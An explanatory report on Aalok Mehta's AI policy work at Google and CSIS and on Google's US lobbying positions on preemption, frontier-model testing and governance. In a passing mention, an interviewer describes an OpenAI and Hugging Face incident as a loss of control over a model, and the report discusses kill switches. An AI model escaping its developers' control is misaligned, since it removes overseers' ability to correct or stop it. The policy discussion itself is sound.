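# Aalok Mehta's work on US AI policy at Google

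## Mehta's job at Google and the public record of it

Aalok Mehta is a technology policy specialist who directs the Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Before that he was the responsible AI policy lead at Google. According to CSIS, in that job he oversaw "policy development and analysis" on a wide range of issues in global AI governance, testing, evaluation and legislation. No job description from Google has been found, so most of what outsiders can know about the job comes from that one sentence from CSIS.

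AI governance means the rules and institutions that governments and companies use to steer how people build and use AI. Testing and evaluation measure what a model can do and how it fails, before and after release. For a policy team, the practical questions are which tests a law should require and who should run them. These questions come up most often about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

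Mehta's remit included legislation, and in 2025 Congress considered a moratorium that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI rules for up to ten years. This was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Early that year, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) also issued a request for information, a notice inviting the public, including companies, to send written views before an agency makes policy. OSTP was gathering comments for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 statement of federal AI policy. Both efforts fit the remit as CSIS describes it, but CSIS does not say which parts Mehta handled. He worked in Washington, but his remit was "global", so US policy was only part of it.

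"Responsible AI", the phrase in Mehta's title, is an industry term for finding and limiting the harm that a company's AI systems might do. Tulsee Doshi described what that involves in a written statement for Google, hosted on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. She began with the design stage, where developers write down potential harms and choose datasets and filters to address them. She then covered adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and simple explanations of the product. Doshi was describing how Google builds AI systems, while Mehta's work, going by the CSIS description, was closer to what governments should ask of the companies that build them.

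### Policy leads, lobbyists and spokespeople

A policy lead at a technology company mostly works out what position the company should take on proposed rules. When a bill or an agency notice appears, the policy staff read it, ask engineers and lawyers how it would affect the products, and draft a position that the rest of the company can accept. Lobbyists, rather than the policy staff, often take that position to congressional offices, and executives often present it at hearings.

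The division is loose in practice. When OpenAI advertised for a congressional lead in Washington, it said the daily work could range from shaping policy documents to preparing the company's leaders for meetings with officials, and might include representing OpenAI "in private and public forums". The OpenAI post was more outward-facing than the one CSIS describes at Google, but it shows how much of such a job can happen out of public view.

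"Lobbyist", by contrast, is a legal category. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, an employee counts as one if he makes more than one lobbying contact with officials and, over three months, spends at least a fifth of his time for that employer on lobbying. The Act excludes some communications, including testimony to a congressional committee and written answers to an agency's published request for comments. Someone could therefore draft a company's entire submission to OSTP without appearing in a lobbying report.

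A company authorises its spokespeople to speak for it, so if an executive tells a reporter what Google wants, the statement can be attributed to both the executive and Google. The executive may have drawn on a policy lead's memo or ignored it, and outsiders will usually never find out which.

### The route to Google

Before Google, Mehta worked in government and at a much smaller AI company. According to CSIS, he worked on wireless and competition issues at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates communications networks. He also worked on AI, 5G and autonomous vehicles at two White House offices, the National Economic Council and the Office of Management and Budget. In the House of Representatives, he was a senior appropriations staffer, one of the people who help write the bills that fund federal agencies. He covered technology, cybersecurity and financial regulators. Much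 AI legislation gives an agency a new task, so it helps to know how agencies are funded. His doctorate, from the University of Southern California, was on US-China competition over AI.

Mehta next worked at OpenAI. Eisenhower Fellowships' *2023 Eisenhower Fellows*, a set of biographies from June 2023, gives his title there as "Lead, U.S. Public Policy". The phrase "US policy lead" refers to this job, not the one at Google. OpenAI then had fewer than 400 employees, and Mehta led its relations with the US government and civil society groups. According to the biography, he engaged with lawmakers while the company sought regulation that would set "rules of the road" for the technology. CSIS adds that he ran policy operations during the launches of the image generator DALL-E 2 and of ChatGPT, both in 2022.

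His time there also shows how dealing with lawmakers differs from appearing as an outside lobbyist. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on ‘Hard’ Regulation Task* (2023) reported that the law firm DLA Piper began federal lobbying for OpenAI in October 2023 and that Akin Gump followed on 21 November. The Eisenhower biography had described Mehta's own contacts with lawmakers months earlier.

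The OpenAI job description is about relationships with lawmakers and advocacy groups, while the Google one is about developing and analysing policy. This is only weak evidence of how the jobs differed, since short biographies are imprecise and people often supply their own. Still, the difference is what one would expect from the size of the two employers. A company of 400 people might need one person to do most of its Washington work, while Google could divide the same work among many.

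CSIS also lists a spell as senior adviser to SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit, without dating it. It probably fell between OpenAI and Google.

### When he was there

The earliest dated record found of Mehta at Google is the Bush Center's *2025 class of Presidential Leadership Scholars announced as program celebrates 10th anniversary* (2025), dated 15 January 2025. It lists him as "Lead, Responsible AI Policy, Google, Washington, DC" among 57 people chosen for a leadership course run jointly by the presidential centers of both Bushes, Bill Clinton and Lyndon Johnson. No start date has been found, but he must have joined after the June 2023 biography and no later than this announcement.

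The end date is a little firmer, though his last day at Google is unknown. He had left by 4 November, when CSIS (2025) announced that he had joined as director of the Wadhwani AI Center. Counting from June 2023, he spent at most about two years and five months at Google, and he probably spent part of that time at SeedAI.

This uncertainty makes it hard to link Google's policy work to him even by timing. Mehta may not yet have worked there in June 2024, when Google published seven principles for AI regulation and endorsed five bills in Congress. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), which answered the request for information on the AI Action Plan, is dated 13 March 2025. That was two months after the Bush Center's list, so he very probably worked at Google by then, but no source found so far connects him with the response.

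### Who spoke for Google on AI policy

The most visible voice was Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google's *Kent Walker* page says he oversees the company's engagement with governments worldwide and features the June 2024 principles among his posts. The Australian National University, announcing an event where he was due to speak, said he also oversaw the creation of Google's AI Principles in 2018 and then chaired the company's AI Responsibility Council.

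Walker was also the one reporters quoted. Claims Journal's *Google Pushes Global Agenda to Educate Workers, Lawmakers on AI* (2025), a Reuters story from 27 January 2025, quotes his argument that getting governments to use AI tools "makes for better AI policy". The story appeared twelve days after the Bush Center identified Mehta as working at Google, and that January is the only month when he is certain to have worked there.

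Karan Bhatia and Alice Friend also spoke for Google on AI policy, as did Tom Lue of Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory. CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Summit Speaker Headshots Bios* (2024) describes Alexandra Belias as leading DeepMind's international public policy work, with a focus on the European Union and the United States. Elsewhere, Google divided AI policy work by product, and by early 2025 a separate manager handled it for Chrome, Android, the Play store and Pixel phones.

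The sources found don't show where Mehta's post fit among these, who managed him, or how many people, if any, worked for him. The title "Responsible AI policy lead" suggests he was in charge of one subject within a larger policy staff. That would put him below Walker and alongside several others with some responsibility for AI policy, but this is a guess from the wording.

### Mehta in Google's lobbying reports

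Companies that employ lobbyists must file quarterly reports that name them and list the subjects they lobbied on. Two of Google's reports, one from before Mehta's known time at the company and one from after, do not list him under science and technology, the heading where most of the AI bills appear. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2024), which covers the third quarter of 2024, lists seven lobbyists under that heading: Ed An, Samantha Dybas, Anna Yu Hegreness, Andrew Ladner, Frannie LaSala, Christy Woodruff and Nick Pearson. Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists the same people, except that it has Stephanie Doherty instead of Pearson.

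Both reports list the TEST AI Act, which concerns facilities for testing AI systems, and the VET AI Act, which concerns voluntary standards for checking them. These testing and evaluation bills overlapped with his subjects, and a policy lead with his remit might well have advised on them. The forms give only the names of the bills, not which side Google took or who at the company had studied them.

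His absence from the two lists is weak evidence, because he may not have joined Google by September 2024 and had left by early November 2025. The four reports in between, for the last quarter of 2024 and the first three quarters of 2025, would show whether Google ever registered him.

Even those would be incomplete because of how Google arranges its filings. In early 2020 the company moved its in-house lobbyists into a new subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC, according to Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025). Google reasoned that its parent company, now without lobbyists, no longer had to register. Senior executives did not work for the subsidiary, so the cost of their lobbying dropped out of the disclosures, and the reported total fell by millions of dollars. Bloomberg Law's *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025) says Google made the change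 because its leaders were tired of reading that it was the country's largest corporate spender on lobbying, as federal records had shown for two years running.

Google disputes that it was concealing anything. It called the subsidiary "a technical change" that follows other companies' practice and complies fully with the law, and it attributed the fall in spending partly to the pandemic and a reorganisation of its government affairs staff. Whatever Google's motive, if Mehta worked outside the subsidiary and met officials only now and then, the reports would include neither his name nor the cost of his time.

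### Talks, testimony and other appearances

Open-web searches turn up no talk, article, testimony or press quotation by Mehta as a Google employee. There may still be a record, because these searches do not reliably cover congressional witness lists, agency comment dockets or the acknowledgments in technical reports, where a policy analyst's name is most likely to appear.

That leaves the Bush Center's list for a leadership course as the only dated public record from his time at Google. It gives his employer, title and city but doesn't describe his work. The lack of a record probably has more to do with his job there than with any reluctance to speak publicly. Since he moved to CSIS, where public speaking is part of the job, NPR, Bloomberg and Fox's LiveNOW have all had him on to talk about AI policy.

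## What Google asked of the US government and Congress

Google's requests to the US government and Congress covered much of what Mehta was responsible for. They are the company's positions, and no source found so far shows that he drafted any of them. The earliest, from June 2024, may date from before he joined Google. Google published the latest, a 2026 paper on AI governance, after he left.

### Seven principles and five bills

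In 2024, state legislators were writing AI laws much faster than Congress was. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, Walker (2024) counted more than 600 state AI bills and argued, as the last of his seven principles, that a national technology needed national rules, aligned with international standards where possible. His first principle was to support responsible innovation, which he took to include spending on safeguards as well as research.

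Walker also wanted regulators to focus on what AI systems produce rather than the computer science behind them. A regulator could then act against a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice but would not dictate how its developer trains the model. On copyright, he defended training on publicly available material but said website owners should be able to opt out with machine-readable tools.

The other three principles were about who should regulate. Walker wanted Congress to fill gaps in existing laws and give existing agencies the power to handle AI in their own fields. A central body, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, would provide technical expertise to agencies overseeing banks or medicines. He saw no need for a single AI regulator, which he compared to a "Department of Engines".

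Walker endorsed five bills from a policy roadmap that four senators had published the month before. PYMNTS's *AI Regulation* names two of them, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Grand Challenges Act. Akin Gump's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024) lists six bills that the senators supported, one of them only for a section on financial regulation. Without that one, the list is very probably Google's:

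- The Future of AI Innovation Act would authorise the US AI Safety Institute, a unit of NIST, to promote voluntary standards. It would also create places to test AI with the national laboratories, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*.
- The AI Grand Challenges Act would offer prizes for AI research. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggested aiming such prizes at problems in science, engineering and medicine, and at secure software and hardware.
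- The CREATE AI Act would authorise the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers shared access to computing power and data.
- The Small Business Technological Advancement Act would make clear that firms can spend certain federally backed loans on business software and cloud computing.
- The Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure the jobs that automation displaces and creates.

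None of these bills would have required a company to test a model before releasing it. The small-business bill would have helped some customers buy cloud computing, which Google sells. The lobbying group TechNet backed at least two of the same bills that September, as Axios (2024) reported. The endorsements were easy to make and reveal little about which binding rules Google would have accepted.

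### The response to OSTP

Google had changed its tone by March 2025, after Donald Trump had returned to office. In 2024, Walker had praised the federal government's "thoughtful approach" under Joe Biden. In March 2025, Google told OSTP that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and often ignored the harm misguided regulation could do.

Google put energy first, calling a possible lack of new electricity supply the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. It cited a projection that AI data centres' power demand would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. It wanted faster permits for power lines and government help to reduce the risk of investing in new power generation. It also asked for steady research funding, easier access to computing for scientists, and the release of government datasets, which it noted could help with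 commercial AI training.

Google wanted government agencies to buy AI faster and from several vendors. It argued that agencies repeat one another's security approvals and depend on old suppliers whose systems cost more and are less secure. It wanted other agencies to accept one agency's security approval, and it opposed special purchasing rules for products just because they contain AI. Google also suggested action against licensing and bundling practices that hold back competition. Google competes for these contracts, so it stood to gain from most of these changes.

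Google's main complaint about export controls was the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to limit where advanced AI chips and models could go. Google said the rule put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies and could damage US competitiveness. It asked for faster licensing, and for more money and better technology for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls, but it did not ask for an end to them.

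Google asked that fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, remain available for AI training. It argued that training does not significantly affect rights holders and that negotiating with each of them would be slow and unpredictable. The passage omits the opt-out for website owners that Walker had offered nine months earlier. On privacy, Google similarly asked for exemptions for publicly available information. It also wanted to keep an easy way to challenge bad patents, citing a study that put the patent office's error rate for software-related technologies at nearly 40%.

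Google proposed assigning liability for each step in an AI system's life to whoever has the most control over that step. A developer often can't see how a business customer uses its model, so under this proposal the customer would manage the risks of that use, with documentation from the developer. Google added that developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers or users. This does not quite follow from the control test, because only the developer controls how well a model's built-in safeguards resist misuse. By that test, a developer should be responsible for weak safeguards.

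Google opposed broad disclosure mandates, arguing that they could expose trade secrets and show attackers how to get around a model's protections. It preferred technical reports and model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits.

Google most wanted the government involved in testing. It said federal agencies have unique expertise in national security, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and should be able to run voluntary evaluations of frontier models in those areas. Google also proposed "home government" testing, in which other countries would accept the results of American tests on American models. This would spare a company that sells worldwide from repeating the tests in each market.

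The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, met several of these requests. It backed faster permits for data centres and power, shared computing for researchers, quicker government adoption of AI, and federal evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. It promoted exports of American AI but called for tighter enforcement of chip export controls. It did not settle the copyright question. The plan did not call for preempting state AI laws, but it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds. OSTP had received more than 10,000 responses, many with similar requests, so the overlap is poor evidence of Google's influence.

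### The state-law moratorium

In its March response, Google also asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws that affect frontier models. It wanted a single national framework for those models. This request was narrower than the moratorium Congress took up two months later, which would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI or automated decisions and would not have replaced those laws with federal rules.

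The House passed the ten-year ban in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate version instead made some federal funding conditional on states' not regulating AI, according to the *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. Some Republicans had doubts. Senator Ron Johnson said a decade "might be a little long", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*, and Senator Rick Scott wanted states to remain free to innovate. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, revised the text to spare "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection rules that also cover AI. Senators still voted 99–1 on 1 July to strike the provision. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the moratorium, recalled that vote when House Republicans revived the idea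 in November.

The evidence that Google wanted the full ten-year ban on state AI rules comes from unnamed sources and a trade association, whereas its request for preemption on frontier models is in its own filing. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* summarised a *Financial Times* story of 18 June, in which unnamed sources said that lobbyists for companies including Google were pressing the Senate for the ban. Chip Pickering, head of the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied for it openly on behalf of members that included Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All four companies declined to comment to the *Financial Times*, according to AppleInsider.

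Even that request went further than those of some rivals. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* found that, in submissions to OSTP, Amazon complained of a patchwork without explicitly asking for preemption, while Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption. Google remained interested after losing the Senate vote. In August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* listed it among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation.

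### The case for preemption and the case against

Google argued that conflicting state rules would slow AI development and that national security is a federal job. The argument is strongest for frontier models. A developer typically releases the same model in every state, so one large state's rules can shape what everyone else gets, and few states have the staff or classified information to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Pickering added that the US needed a single policy to compete with China. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of supporters' statements, a group of regional technology councils argued that start-ups would find it hardest to comply with many different laws.

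Opponents answered that states, unlike Congress, had passed real protections. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, warned the Senate that the moratorium could take away rights millions of Americans already had. The American Economic Liberties Project, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, said the moratorium would block enforcement of dozens of bipartisan laws. Another organisation quoted there objected that the wording was broad enough to cover any state law touching an AI system. ARI accepted that a national approach might have advantages but thought losing important state laws would cancel them out.

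Much of the disagreement is about what would replace the state laws. The moratorium did not require Congress to set national standards, though some supporters described it as a pause that would give Congress time to do so. Companies already free of state rules would also have had less reason to accept federal ones. Google's narrower version avoids part of this problem because it would leave some state laws in place, such as those on automated hiring, but it still depends on Congress passing a worthwhile frontier law.

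The executive branch has since tried other routes. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's AI Act, and a federal court blocked enforcement within days, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

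Google told OSTP on 13 March 2025 that model cards and technical reports were "already an industry norm". Twelve days later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without either. In April it described its testing and documentation in a report to the OECD under a voluntary scheme for AI developers.

Google's Tulsee Doshi told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But Google had opened the experimental model to free users within days, so many people could use it. Google published a card in mid-April, and outside experts complained that it contained too little detail to judge the testing.

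The dispute continued into August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The complaint was about publication and doesn't show that Google skipped the tests. But it is relevant to what Google was asking for in Washington, because if disclosure is an industry norm with no legal deadline, a company can decide for itself when a release is finished enough to need documenting.

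### The 2026 paper

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation (FARO) that the industry would fund and a federal agency would oversee. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. The main model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

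Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model could count as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, though Google considers that a poor guide to danger. NIST or the FARO would soon replace this threshold with a test of what a model can do, such as whether it meaningfully helps with cyberattacks or gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

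Each developer would publish a safety framework stating which levels of risk trigger which precautions, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it would respond to a serious incident. Before releasing a materially new frontier model, the developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework and tested the model properly. Outside auditors would check once a year whether the developer had followed its own procedures. Once there were agreed technical standards, the auditors could also examine the models. Developers could respond to an auditor's findings before the report became final, and the report would go to the FARO confidentially.

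It is unclear how much of this would be compulsory. Google compared the FARO to bodies that write and enforce binding rules, but Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, called the audits "voluntary". In the paper itself, companies "could" hire auditors for the early procedural checks and "could be required" to submit to the later ones.

Walker explained the timing in an interview with the law scholar Kevin Frazier that July, saying it was "time to break the stalemate" between heavy regulation and none (Frazier and Walker, 2026, in *Scaling Laws*). With private funding, the FARO could pay computer scientists market salaries, and it could update its standards faster than Congress can amend a law. Frazier asked whether a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, which he described as a loss of control over a model, called for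 a stronger measure, such as a kill switch. Walker answered that the FARO would work alongside classified government testing and that the aim was to build models safe enough never to need a kill switch.

Frazier suggested that the scheme might protect large companies from competition, or that the FARO might become a slow government agency, as he thought FINRA was doing under the SEC. Walker said the designers should learn from earlier bodies but did not propose a way to protect the FARO's independence. *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (Gondwe, 2026) proposed several safeguards: a public-interest majority on the board, funding required by law, published summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the FARO and the companies it oversees. Google's paper includes none of these, though they would address much of the worry about industry control.

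For everyday AI, Google kept its 2024 view that the government should rely mostly on existing law, but it now accepted some new federal mandates. It wanted chatbots to remind children that they are not people, to avoid game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use, and to direct users who mention self-harm to crisis services. It also supported a federal requirement for hidden watermarks on AI-generated media, for which it already had a system, SynthID. Google separately endorsed several bipartisan workforce bills. It again included a copyright opt-out while maintaining that training is fair use. Gondwe objected that a freelance journalist may never learn that a company has trained on her work, so a right to opt out helps her much less than it helps a large publisher.

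Google's position changed most on frontier models. In 2025, it had asked for voluntary evaluations and told OSTP that governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. It now proposed that a supervised body check models before release. Google also softened its position on state regulation, saying that it had supported state laws requiring safety frameworks and incident reports, and that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. It no longer explicitly called for preemption in the paper, although the kind of federal regulator it described would leave the states much less to do.

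## What Mehta has argued since leaving Google

At CSIS, Mehta has written under his own name about preemption, frontier-model testing and other questions that were part of his job at Google. This work is good evidence of what he thinks now but much weaker evidence of what he argued inside the company, because he may have changed his mind and because a think-tank director can criticise the White House and the industry more freely than a company employee.

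Mehta's commentary on state AI laws appeared on 12 December 2025, a day after President Trump signed an executive order against those laws and about five weeks after CSIS announced Mehta's appointment.

### The order against state AI laws

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that the administration thinks hold back innovation. It also took steps to withhold federal funds, including grants for extending broadband, from states with "onerous" AI laws, and called for federal legislation on AI.

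Mehta noted in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* that an earlier leaked draft had put less emphasis on working with Congress. In the final version, the administration also said it would not seek to preempt state laws on certain subjects, including children's safety and data centres. Mehta took this as a sign that the administration knew how popular those laws were.

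Mehta attributed the order to "AI accelerationists" in the administration, who think that removing obstacles to development may be the most important way to stay ahead of China. He found their view easy to sympathise with. States had considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100, and the existing patchwork of state privacy and data-breach laws already burdened companies, especially small ones.

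Others outside the administration also wanted quick action. The R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* argued that California's AI laws would affect many firms well beyond the state, and warned of even more confusing and costly rules in 2026 if Congress did nothing. That is a good reason to pass a federal law soon, but a weaker reason to sue states before one exists.

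### Mehta's objections

Mehta objected mainly to the administration attacking state laws immediately when the federal framework that might replace them would come "at some indeterminate point in the future".

Mehta began by citing a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% wanted it to put speed first. The survey does not show that people want states to write those rules. Mehta predicted that preempting state laws without replacing them would increase distrust of AI and slow its adoption, at a time when China was investing heavily in adoption.

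He also thought the urgency was false. He wrote that there was little evidence that state laws were significantly slowing AI development, and that they often dealt with well-documented harms, though he expected fragmentation to become a bigger problem later. The lack of evidence doesn't prove much, because many of the laws were so new that they had hardly had time to slow anything.

Mehta doubted that Congress would follow through, because it had been working on comprehensive privacy legislation for more than 20 years. That record is a good reason not to give up state laws in exchange for a promise. But a supporter of the order could also use it to argue that preemption may never happen if it has to wait for Congress.

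Mehta also objected that the administration was treating states as opponents when it could learn from them. He quoted Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Brandeis's argument works for rules on automated housing decisions, which a state can try mostly within its own borders, but less well for rules on frontier models, which can affect users in every state.

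Mehta predicted that the order would probably fail because it relied on uncertain legal interpretations and would almost certainly be challenged in court. The results so far are mixed. The court blocked enforcement in the Colorado case that the Justice Department joined, but the order did not stop states from legislating, and Illinois has since required outside audits of frontier developers.

His last objection was that the US could not credibly ask other governments for a unified approach until it had legislation of its own. Conflicting rules in different countries could burden American companies just as conflicting state rules do.

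Mehta wanted the administration to delay its plans and work on a bill that included preemption and could realistically pass. The bill could draw on what states had learned and on already common practices such as model cards and scaling frameworks, in which companies set out the precautions they will take as their models become more capable.

History mostly supports him on the sequence. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of earlier technologies found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. Congress has preempted mainly to keep a national industry from fragmenting, to stop outlier states from imposing their preferences on everyone else, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security. All of these reasons could justify preemption for frontier models, and Mehta has called preemption "a worthwhile goal".

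### A federal law built from state laws

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Mehta and Laura Caroli, a former senior fellow at his centre, set out what such a law might contain in the CSIS report *Toward a Federal Framework*. Their analysis covers events up to June 2026.

Mehta and Caroli compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal from Anthropic. They found the same four measures in all nine. Developers would write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess each model's dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the risks.

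The state bills became milder over time. California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a way to shut models down completely and put duties on companies that supply computing power. S.B. 53, which he signed a year later, mostly requires disclosure. New York legislators removed a ban on releasing high-risk models from their RAISE Act before it became law.

Mehta and Caroli saw this as the states acting as a laboratory for policy. The most burdensome proposals had failed and more moderate ones had passed, which gave Congress something to build on. They saw Congress beginning to do so in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. The draft combined the states' core measures with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development, a combination close to what Mehta had asked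 for in December.

Mehta and Caroli acknowledged that a measure that survives industry opposition may still be too weak. They called the common measures a minimum and cited a rating by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the best company scored only 34% for risk management maturity. They also discussed Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. No authority could have compelled Anthropic to hold it back, and another company might have released it. Mehta and Caroli argued that only a binding law could guarantee such restraint.

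They also worried about which models the laws would cover. S.B. 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue the year before. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, Mehta and Caroli counted only three such models in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. By that count, the law would not have covered any Google model. They suggested that other states consider letting officials designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

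### The June 2026 order

Mythos also led the White House to consider stricter controls. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The order Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A leaked draft had allowed 90 days.

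Mehta appeared on Bloomberg that day, in a segment CSIS lists as "Mehta: Trump AI Order Replicates Existing AI Efforts". He and a colleague, Lauryn Williams, made the argument in detail in CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models for national security risks before release. Mehta and Williams argued that the order mostly extended this practice to more agencies and might not change what developers did.

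Mehta and Williams also questioned who would carry out the order. It put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, although much of the government's cybersecurity expertise is elsewhere. The White House chief of staff would help decide which models the arrangement covered, and they took this as a sign that politics might count for more than technical knowledge. They thought the delay and the softer text supported the view that technology executives had "astonishing sway" over the executive branch. Even so, they called the order a tentative step in the right direction.

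Some lawyers expected the executive order to matter more. Ropes & Gray described the voluntary framework as having "mandatory implications", and Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* pointed to new cybersecurity mandates. But the mandates that Mehta and Williams describe are instructions to federal agencies, so they don't contradict the claim that little would change for developers.

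Mehta doesn't think pre-release testing would be enough even if it were compulsory. In another 2026 analysis, which he and Caroli quote in their CSIS report, he wrote that a licensing or testing regime "can only be part of the story". Regulators would also need to monitor models after release, respond to incidents and adapt enforcement as the models improve.

### How his views compare with Google's

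Mehta and Google both want a national framework that replaces at least some state laws. They also want to avoid conflicting rules abroad. In March 2025, Google asked the US government to persuade other countries to accept American test results, while Mehta thinks the US needs its own law before it can lead on this.

Google told OSTP that a patchwork of state laws would slow AI development. Mehta accepted that this could happen but had seen little sign of it by December 2025.

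Mehta wants state laws left in place until Congress has a replacement. Google's position is harder to establish. Its March 2025 response asked for preemption and a national framework together, so it doesn't show whether the company would have accepted preemption alone. The response also came nine months before the December order, so it can't show whether Google supported that order. If Google lobbied for the ten-year moratorium, as unnamed sources told the *Financial Times*, it wanted something Mehta has explicitly rejected.

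Mehta's clearest disagreement with Google is over voluntary rules. In 2025, Google wanted voluntary government testing of frontier models and opposed broad disclosure mandates. The June 2026 order gave developers roughly the kind of testing Google had asked for, but Mehta and Williams thought the order was too timid. Mehta also wanted to base legislation partly on model cards, which Google had described to OSTP as an industry norm.

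Google has since moved closer to Mehta's position. Its 2026 paper accepted published safety frameworks, which Mehta and Caroli also recommended, and some form of outside audit. Google and Mehta may still differ on how much should be compulsory, since Google did not make clear whether audits should be.

Mehta and Caroli were also cautious about audits. They reported that states disagreed about requiring outside evaluations, and they warned that legal duties on evaluators could discourage independent researchers. Mehta has continued to cover audits as host of CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*. Episodes released between July and September 2026 include one on the Illinois audit law, one on independent verification organisations, and one on a California proposal to use such organisations.

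Some of Mehta's positions can't be compared with Google's. Google asked for preemption only of laws affecting frontier models, but Mehta's December commentary didn't specify which state laws a federal act should override, so it's unclear whether he would include those on automated hiring, for example. He also listed the unauthorised use of copyrighted material for AI training among the public's concerns without taking a side, whereas Google argues that such training is fair use.

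### Global governance and Anthropic's bill

Mehta returned to international rules on 21 September 2026, when he and Christopher Collins published a report on global AI governance and its implications for an upcoming US-China summit, according to CSIS. The summit, at the White House, was between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping.

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft bill on frontier AI safety (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026). Mehta and his colleague Nicole Errera discussed the bill on the podcast on 29 October.

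*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter piece, summarizes the bill's main terms from the Politico story. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess AI companies periodically, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The government could block a release only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. A federal judge would make the final decision. The bill would also preempt some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

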